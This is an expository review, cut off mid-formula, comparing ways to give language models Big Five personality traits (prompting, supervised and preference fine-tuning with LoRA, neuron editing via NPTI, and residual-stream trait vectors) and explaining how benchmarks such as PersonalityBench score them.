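# Inducing personality in language models: neuron editing, trait vectors, prompting and fine-tuning compared

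## What a target personality is and where a model can be changed

Personality induction means making a large language model write like a person with a chosen temperament, such as talkative or quiet, anxious or calm, careful or careless. Developers want it for role-playing characters, games and therapeutic tools, and social scientists want it for simulating survey respondents. Researchers describe temperament in terms borrowed from human personality psychology, intervene on the model, and then test its answers. Their claims are about the text the model produces and don't depend on whether it has a personality in the sense that a person does.

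A developer who wants a model to be introverted and conscientious can intervene in four places. The developer can write the request into the prompt, or train the model further on suitable text, which changes its weights, the billions of stored numbers it uses for every input. The other two options leave the weights alone and change temporary numbers that the model computes while it writes an answer. These are either the values of individual neurons or the residual stream, a running vector that carries information from one layer to the next. Editing either one requires access to the model's internals, so research on both relies on open-weight models, which anyone can download.

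Prompting a model to take on a personality sometimes fails, and it can bring out traits that weren't requested. *Neuron-Based Personality Trait Induction in Large Language Models* (Deng, Tang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, answers a question about finishing tasks in a noisy office and drawing energy from coworkers. Under a short prompt naming the two target traits, introversion and conscientiousness, the model described a racing mind, distraction and struggling to complete its work. This answer is somewhat introverted, but it is also neurotic, which the prompt didn't request, and close to the opposite of conscientious. When the researchers edited neurons instead, the model described setting aside quiet hours, breaking large tasks into smaller ones and preparing for conversations beforehand. They chose the example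 to illustrate their own method, so it is weak evidence that neuron editing beats prompting, but it does show that the goal is to change the two requested traits without changing the others.

### The Big Five and the personality profile

Nearly all of this research uses the Big Five, a standard model of human personality with five broad traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Each trait is a scale with two poles, so introversion is the low pole of extraversion, not a separate trait. Psychologists also divide each trait into narrower facets, which researchers use to write test questions and descriptions of a target personality.

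Different teams use different names for the poles. The table lists the adjectives from Deng and colleagues' one-line prompts beside the labels that Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use in *PERSONA* for the ten directions they add to the residual stream.

| Trait | Facets | High / low pole, Deng and colleagues | High / low pole, Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | imagination, artistic interests, emotionality, adventurousness, intellect, liberalism | open / closed | inventive / consistent |
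| Conscientiousness | self-efficacy, orderliness, dutifulness, achievement-striving, self-discipline, cautiousness | conscientious / unconscientious | dependable / careless |
| Extraversion | friendliness, gregariousness, assertiveness, activity level, excitement-seeking, cheerfulness | extraverted / introverted | outgoing / solitary |
| Agreeableness | trust, morality, altruism, cooperation, modesty, sympathy | agreeable / disagreeable | compassionate / self-interested |
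| Neuroticism | anxiety, anger, depression, self-consciousness, immoderation, vulnerability | neurotic / calm | nervous / calm |

Low conscientiousness can be described with an insult, such as "careless", or with words many people would happily apply to themselves. *DPN-LE* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the low-conscientiousness descriptions in its data as spontaneous, flexible and adaptable. It might be harder to make a model sound careless than spontaneous, so some of the difference between two papers' results may come from how they describe the low end of the trait rather than from their methods.

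A personality profile is a set of five numbers, one target level for each trait. On a questionnaire scale from 1 to 5, the introverted and conscientious model might have a target of 1.5 for extraversion and 4.5 for conscientiousness. The request doesn't specify the other three traits, so presumably they should stay at the unedited model's levels. A profile can also come from a real person's questionnaire answers, which set targets for all five traits. Most published scores are for the easier task of inducing one pole of one trait at a time. Zheng and colleagues say they did not explore combinations of traits, and Deng and colleagues show combinations only in sample answers like the one about the noisy office.

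### Inside one layer

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a vector (a list of d numbers) called the residual stream. The model is a stack of layers, 32 in LLaMA-3-8B, and each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back. After the last layer, the model converts the most recent token's vector into probabilities for the next token. Because layers add to the stream rather than overwrite it, every later layer can use what an earlier layer or an experimenter added.

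Attention, one of the two parts of a layer, moves information between tokens, which is how the word "introverted" in a prompt can influence a sentence two hundred tokens later. It consists of several heads that work in parallel. Personality Activation Search (PAS), one of the methods compared below, shifts the outputs of selected heads, so it is related to the residual-stream methods.

The second part, the feed-forward block, works on each token separately. In most current open-weight models it has this form:

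h = (σ(xW₁) ⊙ xW₃) W₂

Here x is the token's vector after attention, with d entries. The learned matrices W₁ and W₃ each turn x into a longer list of d′ numbers (14,336 in LLaMA-3-8B). The nonlinear function σ transforms each number in the first list, ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and W₂ maps the product back to length d so that the layer can add it to the residual stream.

Each of those 14,336 positions is a neuron, which makes about 459,000 across the 32 layers. It helps to follow a single one, neuron i. Column i of W₁ combines with x to give one number, which is large when x matches the pattern stored in that column. The usual choice of σ, a function with the name SiLU, leaves a large positive number almost unchanged and squeezes a large negative one to nearly zero. The model then multiplies the result by entry i of xW₃, which serves as a gate. Write aᵢ for the product. The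 matrix W₂ has one row per neuron, wᵢ, and the output of the whole block is a weighted sum of those rows:

h = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + a_d′ w_d′

The output row wᵢ is a fixed direction in the residual stream, and aᵢ sets how far the neuron pushes along it for this token. Editing the neuron changes that distance but not the direction.

Papers define a neuron's value differently. Deng and colleagues use σ(xW₁)ᵢ, the value before the gate is applied, and call the neuron active when this is above zero. Zheng and colleagues use aᵢ, the value after the gate is applied. Adding 1 to the value after the gate always moves the stream by wᵢ, while adding 1 before the gate moves it by wᵢ times the gate's value. If the gate is 0.5, the stream moves by half of wᵢ, and if the gate is −2, it moves by twice wᵢ in the opposite direction.

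Feng and colleagues edit the residual stream directly rather than individual neurons. They choose one layer and replace its stream vector r with r + αv, where v is a trait vector and α is a strength coefficient. The trait vector is a direction that stands for a pole such as "outgoing". A negative α moves r away from that pole.

The four interventions differ in how long they last and how easily they can be undone. A prompt changes only the input. It takes up space in the context, and the model has to attend to it again at every token. Fine-tuning changes matrices such as W₁ and W₂ and affects every input until someone restores the old ones. A developer can switch neuron edits and added vectors on or off between replies. Both of these methods start from prompts. Deng and colleagues find their neurons by comparing the model's replies under introverted and extraverted descriptions, and Feng and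 colleagues compute a trait vector from replies under contrasting system prompts. Part of what these methods capture must therefore be what a good prompt already does inside the model.

### Three yardsticks

The oldest test is the questionnaire. Researchers ask the model to rate each item of a human personality inventory. A common choice is IPIP-NEO, a public-domain Big Five questionnaire with versions of 120 and 300 items, which describe behavior such as making friends easily. The answers yield five trait scores to compare with a target profile. Zheng and colleagues score their method by the distance between the model's trait scores and the profiles of 300 real people, so a lower number is better. Questionnaires are easy to run and give numbers on a familiar scale, but Ma, Zhang and Weng report in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* that small changes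 in prompt wording shift the results.

A questionnaire collects a model's self-descriptions. To test its behavior, researchers ask open questions and have the answers rated, usually by another language model (a judge), which is fast but has its own biases. Deng and colleagues also recruited five people to rank the answers from competing methods. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) uses a statistical classifier, trained on essays by human writers, to infer trait scores from text.

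The remaining measure is graded control, in which the researcher sets an intervention to several strengths and checks whether the trait changes accordingly. Feng and colleagues' "outgoing" vector gave usable control, with ratings of 23.2 at a coefficient of −1, 45.4 at zero, 85.0 at +1 and 97.7 at +2 on a scale of 0 to 100. Over the same settings, the "self-interested" vector raised the rating only from 4.8 to 20.8.

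A method can change a trait strongly without giving fine control over it. In *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, putting worked examples of the trait into the prompt separated high from low extraversion more widely than any other kind of prompt. However, nearly every item on one test of open answers then got the top rating of 5. This is acceptable if the goal is a caricature, but not if the model should be only slightly outgoing.

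The name of a questionnaire can mislead readers about how a paper measured personality. Feng and colleagues report scores on BFI-44, a 44-item Big Five questionnaire, but they rewrite each item as a scenario and have a judge model rate the tested model's response on a 5-point scale. Their scores should therefore be grouped with rated answers rather than self-reports.

### How PersonalityBench works

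The closest thing to a common test for free-text answers is PersonalityBench, which Deng and colleagues built along with their neuron-editing method. It has a large set of questions for finding the neurons that go with a trait and a small separate set for scoring the answers.

Each item in the large set pairs a personality description with a situational question. The researchers had ChatGPT write the descriptions by expanding the facet adjectives, or their antonyms for the low poles, into a few second-person sentences. They corrected one description per pole by hand and used these ten as examples for many more. Zheng and colleagues count 80 descriptions for each pole.

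The questions needed more care because ordinary ones do not distinguish personalities. An introvert and an extravert may give similar answers when asked what they usually do at the weekend. Deng and colleagues therefore combined a facet, a behavior from the 300-item IPIP-NEO that reflects it, and an everyday topic from UltraChat, a large collection of chat dialogues. They asked ChatGPT for scenarios of at least 100 words built on a dilemma or a conflict of priorities, each ending by asking what the respondent would feel or do. The scenarios could not use words like "enthusiastic", which would reveal the answer. ChatGPT then checked each question for faults, including moral or emotional slant, and rewrote it.

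The conference version of the paper, by Deng, Tang and colleagues (2025), includes a worked example for extraversion. The behavior is making friends easily, the topic is travel and cultural exchange, and the resulting question offers a choice between a group fitness class and exercising alone at home. The model writes that it is "all about that group fitness vibe" when given an extraverted description, and chooses home when given an introverted one, saying it won't have to worry there about other people's opinions. The question has little to do with travel, and its 21 words are far short of 100, so it is probably a simplified illustration and not a typical item.

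This procedure produced 180,000 items, about 36,000 per trait. The test set has only 450 questions, about 90 per trait. Its scenarios are based on SocialIQA, an existing dataset of questions about everyday social situations. Because the identification questions had a different starting point, a method that merely fits them is somewhat less likely to do well on the test, though the researchers wrote both sets in a similar way.

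Five undergraduates checked 400 of the questions, half from each set, along with 50 descriptions. For each question, they judged whether people at opposite poles would answer differently, described how, and looked for bias. The share of questions that at least three of the five accepted as valid ranged from 90% for extraversion to 99% for agreeableness. For freedom from bias, the range was 94% to 99%. The sample covers nearly half of the test set but only about one in 900 of the identification items. The five also judged only how people *would* answer, and nobody collected answers from actual introverts and extraverts. So the check supports the claim that the questions are sensible, but it is weaker evidence that they measure the trait as a psychologist would.

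To score a method, the researchers have the model answer the test questions in at most 300 words each. Even without a personality prompt, they tell the model to imagine that it is a real person, so an unedited model doesn't answer in its usual assistant voice. For each answer, ChatGPT writes a short explanation and then rates from 1 to 5 how strongly the answer reflects the trait. It rates fluency separately on the same scale.

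### Why an unedited model scores 6

The published trait score is a sum over two runs, one with the method pushing toward the high pole and one toward the low pole. Let H and L be the trait's average ratings in the high and low runs. A small L means the low run succeeded, so L has to be reversed before it is added. The score is therefore H + (6 − L). Deng and colleagues leave this rule implicit, but *Beyond Static Personas* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026), which uses the same benchmark, states it.

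score = H + (6 − L) = 6 + (H − L)

A perfect method has H = 5 and L = 1 and scores 10. A method that does nothing scores 6, whatever the model's natural temperament, because the two runs produce the same answers and H equals L. Zheng and colleagues' results fit this almost exactly. With their edit at zero strength, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, scored between 5.96 and 6.04 on the five traits and 5.99 on average. Zheng and colleagues describe the scale as running from 1 to 10, but the lowest possible score is 2, because the score is the sum of two ratings of at least 1. A score clearly below 6 would mean that the method had pushed the trait the wrong way.

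The useful range therefore runs from about 6 (no effect) to 10 (a perfect result), so scores look better than they are when read as marks out of ten. In Deng and colleagues' experiments, PAS averaged 6.93 on LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, less than a quarter of the way from no effect to a perfect result.

The sum also hides which pole was harder to reach. Chat models start out agreeable, as *Psychological Steering in LLMs* notes, and in Feng and colleagues' ratings the unedited model already scored 90.8 out of 100 for compassionate and 93.5 for dependable. If a model's unedited answers average 4.5 for agreeableness, a method can gain at most half a point by making it more agreeable, but up to 3.5 points by making it disagreeable. A method that could only raise agreeableness would score at most 6.5. For traits the model already shows strongly, a high score mostly reflects how well the method suppresses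 them.

Variance and fluency usually accompany the trait score. The variance is also a sum over the two poles, and a low value means that the trait came through about equally strongly across answers. Fluency is a sum without the subtraction, so fluent text scores close to 10, and any shortfall means that the method made the text less fluent.

Fine-tuning averaged 9.61 out of 10 on the trait scale in Deng and colleagues' tests on LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, so another method could improve on it by at most 0.39 of a point. Wei and colleagues consider the benchmark relatively easy for this reason, and they built a harder one, SPBench, which also has 90 questions per trait but spreads them over 30 topics. Fine-tuning's score fell to 9.27 on SPBench.

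## Prompting and fine-tuning a model toward a trait

The simplest way to give a model a trait is to name the trait in the prompt. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating and Inducing Personality in Pre-trained Language Models*, wrote "You are a/an X person" and replaced X with one adjective, such as "open" or "neurotic". Deng and colleagues put their adjectives into a longer instruction that told the model to answer as that person and not to overthink. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BIG5-CHAT*, used the trait's psychological name with a level, as in "high openness". Other prompts explain what the trait involves or show how someone who has it talks. The table shows six forms of prompt for high openness.

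| Form | Prompt for high openness |
|---|---|
| One adjective | You are an open person. |
| Trait and level | You are a person with high openness. |
| Keywords | I am imaginative, creative, artistically appreciative, aesthetic, reflective … |
| Description (P²) | You have a vivid imagination and a deep appreciation for art and beauty. … |
| Few-shot examples | Ten sample replies from speakers high in openness, followed by the question |
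| Graded adjectives | You are very imaginative, very creative and very curious. |

The keywords come from Li and colleagues. Deng and colleagues showed the description to their data checkers as an example of a good one. The graded line is only an illustration.

### How P² produces its description

P² (Personality Prompting) is Jiang and colleagues' procedure for writing the description automatically. The researcher starts with the one-adjective prompt and replaces the adjective with a list of words that psychologists use for the trait or, for the low end of a trait, with antonyms that a language model supplies. The researcher then gives this list to the model that will play the role, asks it to write a few sentences about such a person, and puts those sentences before every question.

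Jiang and colleagues expected several short sentences to work better than a single instruction. They also thought a description drawn from the model's own knowledge would suit it better than one a human found by trial and error. Later comparisons don't always test this second idea. Deng and colleagues, for example, report results for P² using descriptions they generated with ChatGPT rather than with the smaller models they tested.

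P² raised GPT-3.5's openness score from 3.50 to 4.54 and its agreeableness score from 3.58 to 5.00, on a 1–5 scale, in a 120-item questionnaire based on IPIP-NEO. The one-adjective prompt raised them to 4.12 and 4.46. The two prompts did equally well on conscientiousness and extraversion. They differed most on neuroticism. Telling GPT-3.5 that it was a neurotic person lowered its neuroticism score from 3.12 to 2.83, while the P² description raised it to 3.75.

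The descriptions also changed traits that the researchers hadn't targeted. The extraversion description raised conscientiousness from 3.83 to 4.54 and cut neuroticism from 3.12 to 1.58. GPT-3.5 evidently associated extraversion with being organized and calm as well as sociable. A developer who wants an anxious, disorganized extravert would have to include those traits in the description.

To check that the effect went beyond questionnaires, Jiang and colleagues had the model write short essays about hypothetical situations. They recruited 100 people online to judge the essays, 50 for P² and 50 for a prompt built by automatic word search. Each person compared essays written under a description high or low in a trait with one the model wrote without a personality prompt. For P², 90% recognized the extraverted essay and 92% the introverted one, but only 45% recognized low conscientiousness.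 There was only one essay for each pole, so these percentages depend heavily on what the model happened to write.

### Examples and graded adjectives

A few-shot prompt contains sample replies for the model to imitate. The evidence on how well this works is contradictory. Li and colleagues gave models ten replies from their dataset and told them that the replies came from "people like you". LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct then averaged 3.7 on the IPIP-NEO questionnaire with high-trait examples and 2.3 with low-trait ones, compared with 4.9 and 1.4 for the trait-and-level prompt. The 8B version no longer gave usable answers with these examples.

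Handa, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Personality as a Probe for LLM Evaluation*, got much better results by putting examples in the prompt (few-shot prompting). They tested Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, and LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, and used a classifier to decide whether the replies showed the target trait. On a scale from 0 to 1, few-shot prompting raised LLaMA's extraversion score by 0.94 and its neuroticism score by 0.99, about as much as fine-tuning did (0.90 and 1.00). The exception was agreeableness, which few-shot prompting raised by 0.32 and fine-tuning by 0.95.

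Two differences probably explain the disagreement. First, Handa and colleagues' prompt shows examples of all five traits and then asks for one of them, which makes clear how the traits differ and which one the researchers want. Li and colleagues' prompt leaves the model to infer the trait from the examples alone. Second, the tests differ in how closely they resemble the examples. Writing a reply in the style of ten other replies requires much less generalization than rating oneself on a questionnaire item about making friends. The wide separation that *Psychological Steering in LLMs* found with worked examples also came from open answers, which fits this explanation.

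None of these prompts is designed to set a trait to an intermediate level. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) did this by putting qualifiers in front of trait adjectives. Their nine-level scale runs from "extremely" with the low-pole adjective, through "a bit" and "neither … nor", to "extremely" with the high-pole adjective. A developer who wants an extraversion score of 3.5 might write "a bit talkative, a bit energetic", and can set the other four traits the same way in the same prompt. The qualifiers have no fixed numerical meaning, so the developer has to test what score "a bit" produces in a given model, and the result may differ in the next one.

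### What prompting depends on

Wording matters much more for some traits than for others. In Deng and colleagues' tests on LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, where a score of 6 means no effect and 10 is perfect, the one-adjective prompt averaged 8.39 and the description averaged 9.43. Nearly all of that difference came from neuroticism, where the description raised the score from 7.18 to 9.54, and openness, where it raised the score from 6.31 to 9.21. On the other three traits, the two prompts scored within 0.04 of each other.

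The one-adjective prompt for openness had little effect on any of the four models that Deng and colleagues tested, with scores between 6.08 and 6.64. This is probably because the adjectives are ambiguous. In everyday English, an open person is candid and a closed person is secretive, and neither word suggests imagination or an interest in art. Using a description instead of a single adjective removes this ambiguity.

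Whether the longer prompt works better depends on the base model. On Gemma-2-9B, the description again scored higher than the adjective, averaging 8.86 to 7.91. The adjective scored higher on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (8.55 to 8.27) and Mistral-7B-Instruct (7.98 to 7.41). Mistral's score for agreeableness fell from 8.46 with the adjective to 6.83 with the description. These are all small models, and larger ones respond more strongly to the same words. With the trait-and-level prompt, Li and colleagues found an average gap between the high and low poles of 2.4 points on IPIP-NEO for the 8B LLaMA and 3.5 points for the 70B version.

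A prompt's effect can also fade over a long conversation, which researchers call persona drift. The prompt usually sits at the start, and at every new token the model divides its attention between the prompt and everything that has come since. After twenty exchanges, a sentence about being introverted is a tiny part of the text and the model's own earlier replies are a large part, so one reply in the usual assistant voice makes another more likely.

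*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024) tested for drift by having two chatbots with different system prompts talk to each other. LLaMA-2-70B-chat and GPT-3.5 both drifted noticeably from their instructions within eight rounds. The prompts included many kinds of instruction, not Big Five traits in particular, and both models are old, so it's unclear how quickly a current model would lose a trait.

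The personality experiments described above can't settle this because they score single replies. Handa and colleagues report a "stability" score that is nearly the same for few-shot prompting (0.0366) and fine-tuning (0.0363), but it measures how consistent a method is across benchmarks, not over the length of a conversation.

### Supervised and preference training

Fine-tuning moves the trait from the prompt into the weights. In supervised fine-tuning, each training example consists of a context x, such as a friend's remark, and a reply y that shows the trait. Training adjusts the weights to make each token of y more probable given x and the tokens before it:

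loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Fine-tuning a model on replies written by extraverts makes it more likely to write as they do. It also picks up whatever else the replies have in common, such as their length, their slang or the age of their writers.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs. For the same context x, the developer supplies a reply y⁺ to encourage and a reply y⁻ to discourage. Li and colleagues used opposite poles of one trait, so a model learning high openness has a high-openness reply as y⁺ and a low-openness reply to the same remark as y⁻. The loss for one pair is

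loss = −log σ( β [ log p(y⁺|x)/p₀(y⁺|x) − log p(y⁻|x)/p₀(y⁻|x) ] )

Here p is the probability under the model being trained, p₀ is the probability under the model before training, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. At the start p equals p₀, so the bracket is zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. The loss falls as y⁺ becomes more likely and y⁻ less likely than before training.

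The constant β controls how far the model has to move to satisfy the objective. Li and colleagues set it to 0.1. At that setting, training has to multiply the odds of y⁺ over y⁻ by about 6,700 to halve the loss on a pair. Modest changes to each token's probability can produce a factor this large, because the probability of a whole reply is a product over many tokens, but the setting still leaves the model plenty of room to drift from its original behavior.

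Because the two replies answer the same remark, much of what they share cancels out, including the topic. Supervised training has no such contrast.

### The LoRA update

Retraining every weight in a large model takes a lot of memory, so developers usually turn to low-rank adaptation (LoRA) for both kinds of training. It replaces a weight matrix W with

W′ = W + BA

The original W has d rows and k columns. B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, so BA has the same shape as W and the layer can use W + BA in place of W. Training changes only A and B. B starts at zero, so the model initially behaves as it did before fine-tuning.

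Keeping the rank r small reduces the number of parameters to train. In LLaMA-3-8B, a square attention matrix is 4,096 by 4,096 and holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, A and B together hold 65,536, or one for every 256 in W. The update can then change the layer's output in only eight independent directions, but judging by the results, that is enough to teach a model a style of speech.

A developer can store A and B as a small separate file (an adapter) and load it for conversations that need that personality. Alternatively, the developer can permanently add BA to W, so the model runs exactly as fast as it did before fine-tuning.

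Deng and colleagues trained their comparison models with LoRA at rank 8, a learning rate of 1e-4 that decayed along a cosine curve, and a batch size of 8. They call the result the upper limit of their neuron-editing method, probably because training can change the weights in whatever way best reproduces the trait, while their method can only turn existing neurons up or down by a fixed rule.

This upper bound is expected but not mathematically guaranteed, and even a prompt sometimes exceeded it. On neuroticism, the description prompt scored 9.54 and the fine-tuned model 9.42. Five people ranked the answers from five methods and put the description prompt marginally ahead of fine-tuning overall, with average ranks of 2.32 and 2.37.

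### How BIG5-CHAT was built

Few datasets contain both conversations and the personality test scores of the people in them. Li and colleagues worked around this by combining two sources. PsychGenerator contains 846,304 Facebook posts with the Big Five scores of the people who wrote them. SODA is a collection of everyday social dialogues generated with GPT-3.5.

The expert generators are five copies of LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, one per trait. Each was trained to complete a post from its first five words and a label such as "Openness - high", which sets whether the copy writes as a high or low scorer. For each trait, posts by the highest-scoring third of writers were labeled "high" and posts by the lowest-scoring third "low".

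The expert generators sounded like Facebook users but were not much good at conversation. Their sample outputs include "rusted root at the lilac festival" and "do not pass go, do not collect $200". The researchers therefore used them only to influence a larger model, LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct, while it wrote replies to SODA dialogues. At each step both models assign a score to every possible next token, and the method adds the scores:

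z = z_base + 0.5 × z_expert

The large model keeps the reply coherent, and the expert generator pushes it toward words that people with the trait use. Generating one reply for each of the ten poles in each of 10,000 SODA scenarios produced 100,000 short dialogues.

Li and colleagues describe the dataset as grounded in human writing, which is true only indirectly. GPT-3.5 wrote the situations, and no person wrote the replies. The human writing came from Facebook posts, which influenced the replies statistically and whose writers had a median age of 22. This influence appears to make a difference. Two graduate students compared 200 of the replies with ones the 70B model wrote from a simple prompt giving the trait and level. They judged the dataset's replies more expressive of the trait in 50% of comparisons and less expressive in 10%, and the figures for realism were similar.

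### Training against prompting in BIG5-CHAT

Li and colleagues trained the 8B and 70B LLaMA models on the dataset with LoRA, once using supervised fine-tuning and once using DPO. Their main claim is that both methods beat prompting on questionnaires. The table gives IPIP-NEO scores averaged over the five traits for the high and low poles, with the gap between them in brackets.

| Method | LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, high / low (gap) | LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct, high / low (gap) |
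|---|---|---|
| No personality prompt | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| Ten examples | no usable answers | 3.7 / 2.3 (1.4) |
| Trait and level | 4.5 / 2.1 (2.4) | 4.9 / 1.4 (3.5) |
| Description by GPT-4o | 4.6 / 1.7 (2.9) | 4.8 / 1.5 (3.3) |
| Keywords | 4.7 / 1.5 (3.2) | 4.9 / 1.2 (3.7) |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 4.4 / 2.0 (2.4) | 4.9 / 1.2 (3.7) |
| DPO | 4.7 / 2.3 (2.4) | 4.9 / 1.2 (3.7) |

The claim holds against few-shot examples. It also holds against the trait-and-level prompt on the 70B model, but training's lead there is only 0.2 of a point. On the 8B model, training didn't widen the gap. The keyword prompt equaled training on the larger model and clearly beat it on the smaller one. On the study's other questionnaire, the 44-item BFI, training had a small lead over the trait-and-level prompt on both models, but at least one of the richer prompts again did better than either kind of training.

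Li and colleagues leave the richer prompts out of their main comparison because they consider them circular. Words such as "talkative", "lazy" and "anxious" appear in both the keyword prompts and the questionnaires, so a model could score well by matching words. This objection is reasonable, especially for the keyword lists. It is less convincing for the GPT-4o descriptions, since GPT-4o was only asked for a paragraph about someone with the trait, and any decent paragraph about extraverts is likely to contain "talkative".

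The prompt given to the trained models during the questionnaire still named the trait and the level, as it had during training. The experiment therefore compares prompting plus training with prompting alone, and the training did not improve the 8B model's IPIP-NEO scores.

The correlations between traits provide better evidence for training. The five traits are correlated in people, and Li and colleagues measured how far each method's correlations were from those of 619,000 human respondents, with 0 meaning identical. Supervised fine-tuning scored 1.55, DPO 2.06 and the trait-and-level prompt 2.10. So supervised fine-tuning produced somewhat more realistic correlations, while DPO was hardly different from prompting.

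Li and colleagues also used a classifier to detect the trait in replies to new SODA situations. DPO scored highest, and supervised fine-tuning scored about the same as prompting. However, the classifier was trained on the same Facebook posts as the expert generators, which gives a model trained on BIG5-CHAT an advantage much like the one they object to in the keyword prompts.

### Effects on reasoning

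Li and colleagues tested whether inducing a personality made the models worse at other tasks by running them on eight reasoning and knowledge benchmarks. On the 70B model, supervised fine-tuning appeared to improve reasoning. Models trained toward the high pole of a trait averaged 60.1 and those trained toward the low pole averaged 59.1, compared with 54.5 for the original model and about 50 for the original model with a prompt specifying the trait and level.

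The improvement is probably an artifact. Most of it comes from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test with five options, on which the original 70B model scored 27.0%, close to guessing, while the much smaller 8B model scored 51.8%. The 70B model presumably wasn't answering in the expected format, and training fixed that. Without CommonsenseQA, the benchmark average is 56.2 for the original model and 56.6 and 55.8 for the supervised ones, so on this evidence supervised training neither helped nor hurt. Prompting still lowers the average by about six points.

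DPO had more erratic effects. The 70B model trained with DPO to be neurotic solved 15.2% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school math questions, compared with 91.0% for the one trained to be calm and 80.6% for the original model. Prompting for neuroticism also lowered the score sharply, to 26.0%, but supervised fine-tuning for the same trait lowered it only to 76.0%.

Supervised training gave worse results on the 8B model. Average GSM8K accuracy fell from 64.7% to 14.5% for models trained toward the high pole of a trait and to 12.1% for those trained toward the low pole. The models trained for low openness and low extraversion solved almost none of the problems. With DPO, the high-pole models averaged 70.6% and the low-pole models 38.9%. Most experiments on neuron edits and trait vectors use models of about this size, so the 8B figures are the more relevant comparison.

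Li and colleagues also point out that the 70B model reasoned better when it was made conscientious, agreeable, introverted or calm, and that psychologists have found similar patterns in people. The 8B model showed the opposite pattern for neuroticism, with its neurotic DPO version averaging 42.4 and its calm one 23.4.

### What a profile costs to train

A prompt needs no training data, and a developer can change the profile by editing a few words. Few-shot prompting needs perhaps ten good examples per pole. Fine-tuning needs far more, although estimates vary widely. BIG5-CHAT has 10,000 replies for each pole, while Handa and colleagues trained their adapters on roughly 2,000 high-trait examples covering all five traits.

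Computing time also varies. Each of Li and colleagues' runs on the 70B model took about 24 hours on four NVIDIA A6000 graphics cards. Deng and colleagues report 0.26 seconds of training per question for the 8B model on a single A800, or about 2.6 hours for the 36,000 questions of one trait.

These are modest sums for a single trait, but there are many possible profiles. Handa and colleagues trained a separate rank-64 adapter for the high pole of each trait, which makes five runs per model. Adding the low poles would make ten. A dataset like BIG5-CHAT, in which every example names its trait and level, could in principle teach all ten poles in one run, and the prompt would then select among them. But a profile sets all five traits together, which gives 32 combinations of high and low, or 3,125 with five levels per trait. Training a separate model for each of the 3,125 is impractical.

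Li and colleagues suggest mixing the training data for several traits, or adding the scores of several expert generators while the model writes, but they tested only one trait at a time. Their labels have only two levels, so no training examples are labeled as moderate. Developers can instead train one adapter for each pole of a trait, then scale and merge the adapters, which avoids a new training run for every profile.

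## Finding and editing personality neurons

Editing neurons can give a model a trait without training or a personality description in the prompt. Later work starts from Neuron-based Personality Trait Induction (NPTI), which Deng and colleagues introduced together with PersonalityBench. They look for neurons that behave differently when a model writes as, for example, an extravert rather than an introvert, then change those neurons' values while the model answers new questions. The approach goes back to Dai and colleagues, who traced individual facts to particular feed-forward neurons and named them knowledge neurons. The idea of switching neurons off comes from Tang and colleagues, who found that switching off the neurons for one language weakened a model's output in that language and hardly affected the others.

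### How NPTI selects neurons

The search uses the 36,000 or so PersonalityBench items for one trait. The model answers the situational questions under high-pole descriptions and under low-pole ones. For every token it writes, the researchers check whether each neuron is active, which for them means that σ(xW₁) is above zero. They then work out the share of tokens on which neuron i was active, separately for the two poles, and subtract one share from the other:

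δᵢ = Prᵢ(high) − Prᵢ(low)

A neuron is assigned to the high pole if its δ is above 10% and to the low pole if its δ is below −10%. All other neurons are left unchanged.

Suppose a neuron is active on 55% of the tokens in extraverted answers and 35% of the tokens in introverted ones. Its δ is 0.20, so the method classes it as an extraversion neuron. A neuron that is active on 80% of tokens in both kinds of answer has a δ of zero, and the method ignores it. The method compares opposite poles because most neurons that are often active in extraverted answers deal with grammar, punctuation or the topic of the question, which introverted answers need too.

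The subtraction doesn't remove everything unrelated to temperament. In Deng and colleagues' example about the fitness class, only the extraverted answer is full of slang, so a neuron that responds to slang or exclamation marks would pass the test. Whether such a neuron is related to extraversion depends on how broadly one defines the trait. The personality description also stays in the context while the model writes, so some of the selected neurons may be responding to the description rather than the answer.

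The 10% rule also measures only how often a neuron is active, not how strongly. A neuron whose value goes from 0.1 in introverted answers to 3 in extraverted ones is active in both, so its δ is zero and the method misses it. A neuron whose value stays near zero can qualify because of tiny changes. With this many answers, a difference of ten percentage points is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it may still be unimportant.

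Deng and colleagues give one example of a neuron selected for high agreeableness, number 12,975 in layer 15. When they prompted the model to be agreeable, most of the neuron's values were above zero. When they prompted it to be disagreeable, most were just below zero. SiLU never gives an output below about −0.28, so any mostly inactive neuron would show the same bunching near zero. Deng and colleagues compare this neuron to a "sentiment neuron" that other researchers had found in an older type of network, whose sign matched the sentiment of the text. About 21,000 neurons were selected for high agreeableness, and the others may not be as clear.

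### The edit, with one neuron worked through

To push the model toward the high pole, NPTI replaces each neuron's value n with a new value n′:

| Neuron | New value |
|---|---|
| Belongs to the high pole | n′ = n + γ · a₉₅ · f(δ) |
| Belongs to the low pole | n′ = min(0, n) |
| Neither | n′ = n |

To push toward the low pole, the researchers swap the first two rules. The strength coefficient γ is the same for every neuron, and they set it to 1.4 for LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct. The number a₉₅ is the neuron's own 95th-percentile value, meaning that its original value is lower than this on 95% of tokens. It scales the addition to the neuron's normal range, so a neuron that usually reaches 4 gets twice as large a push as one that usually reaches 2. The weighting function f gives a larger push to neurons that differ more between the poles:

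f(δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(|δ| − 0.15)))

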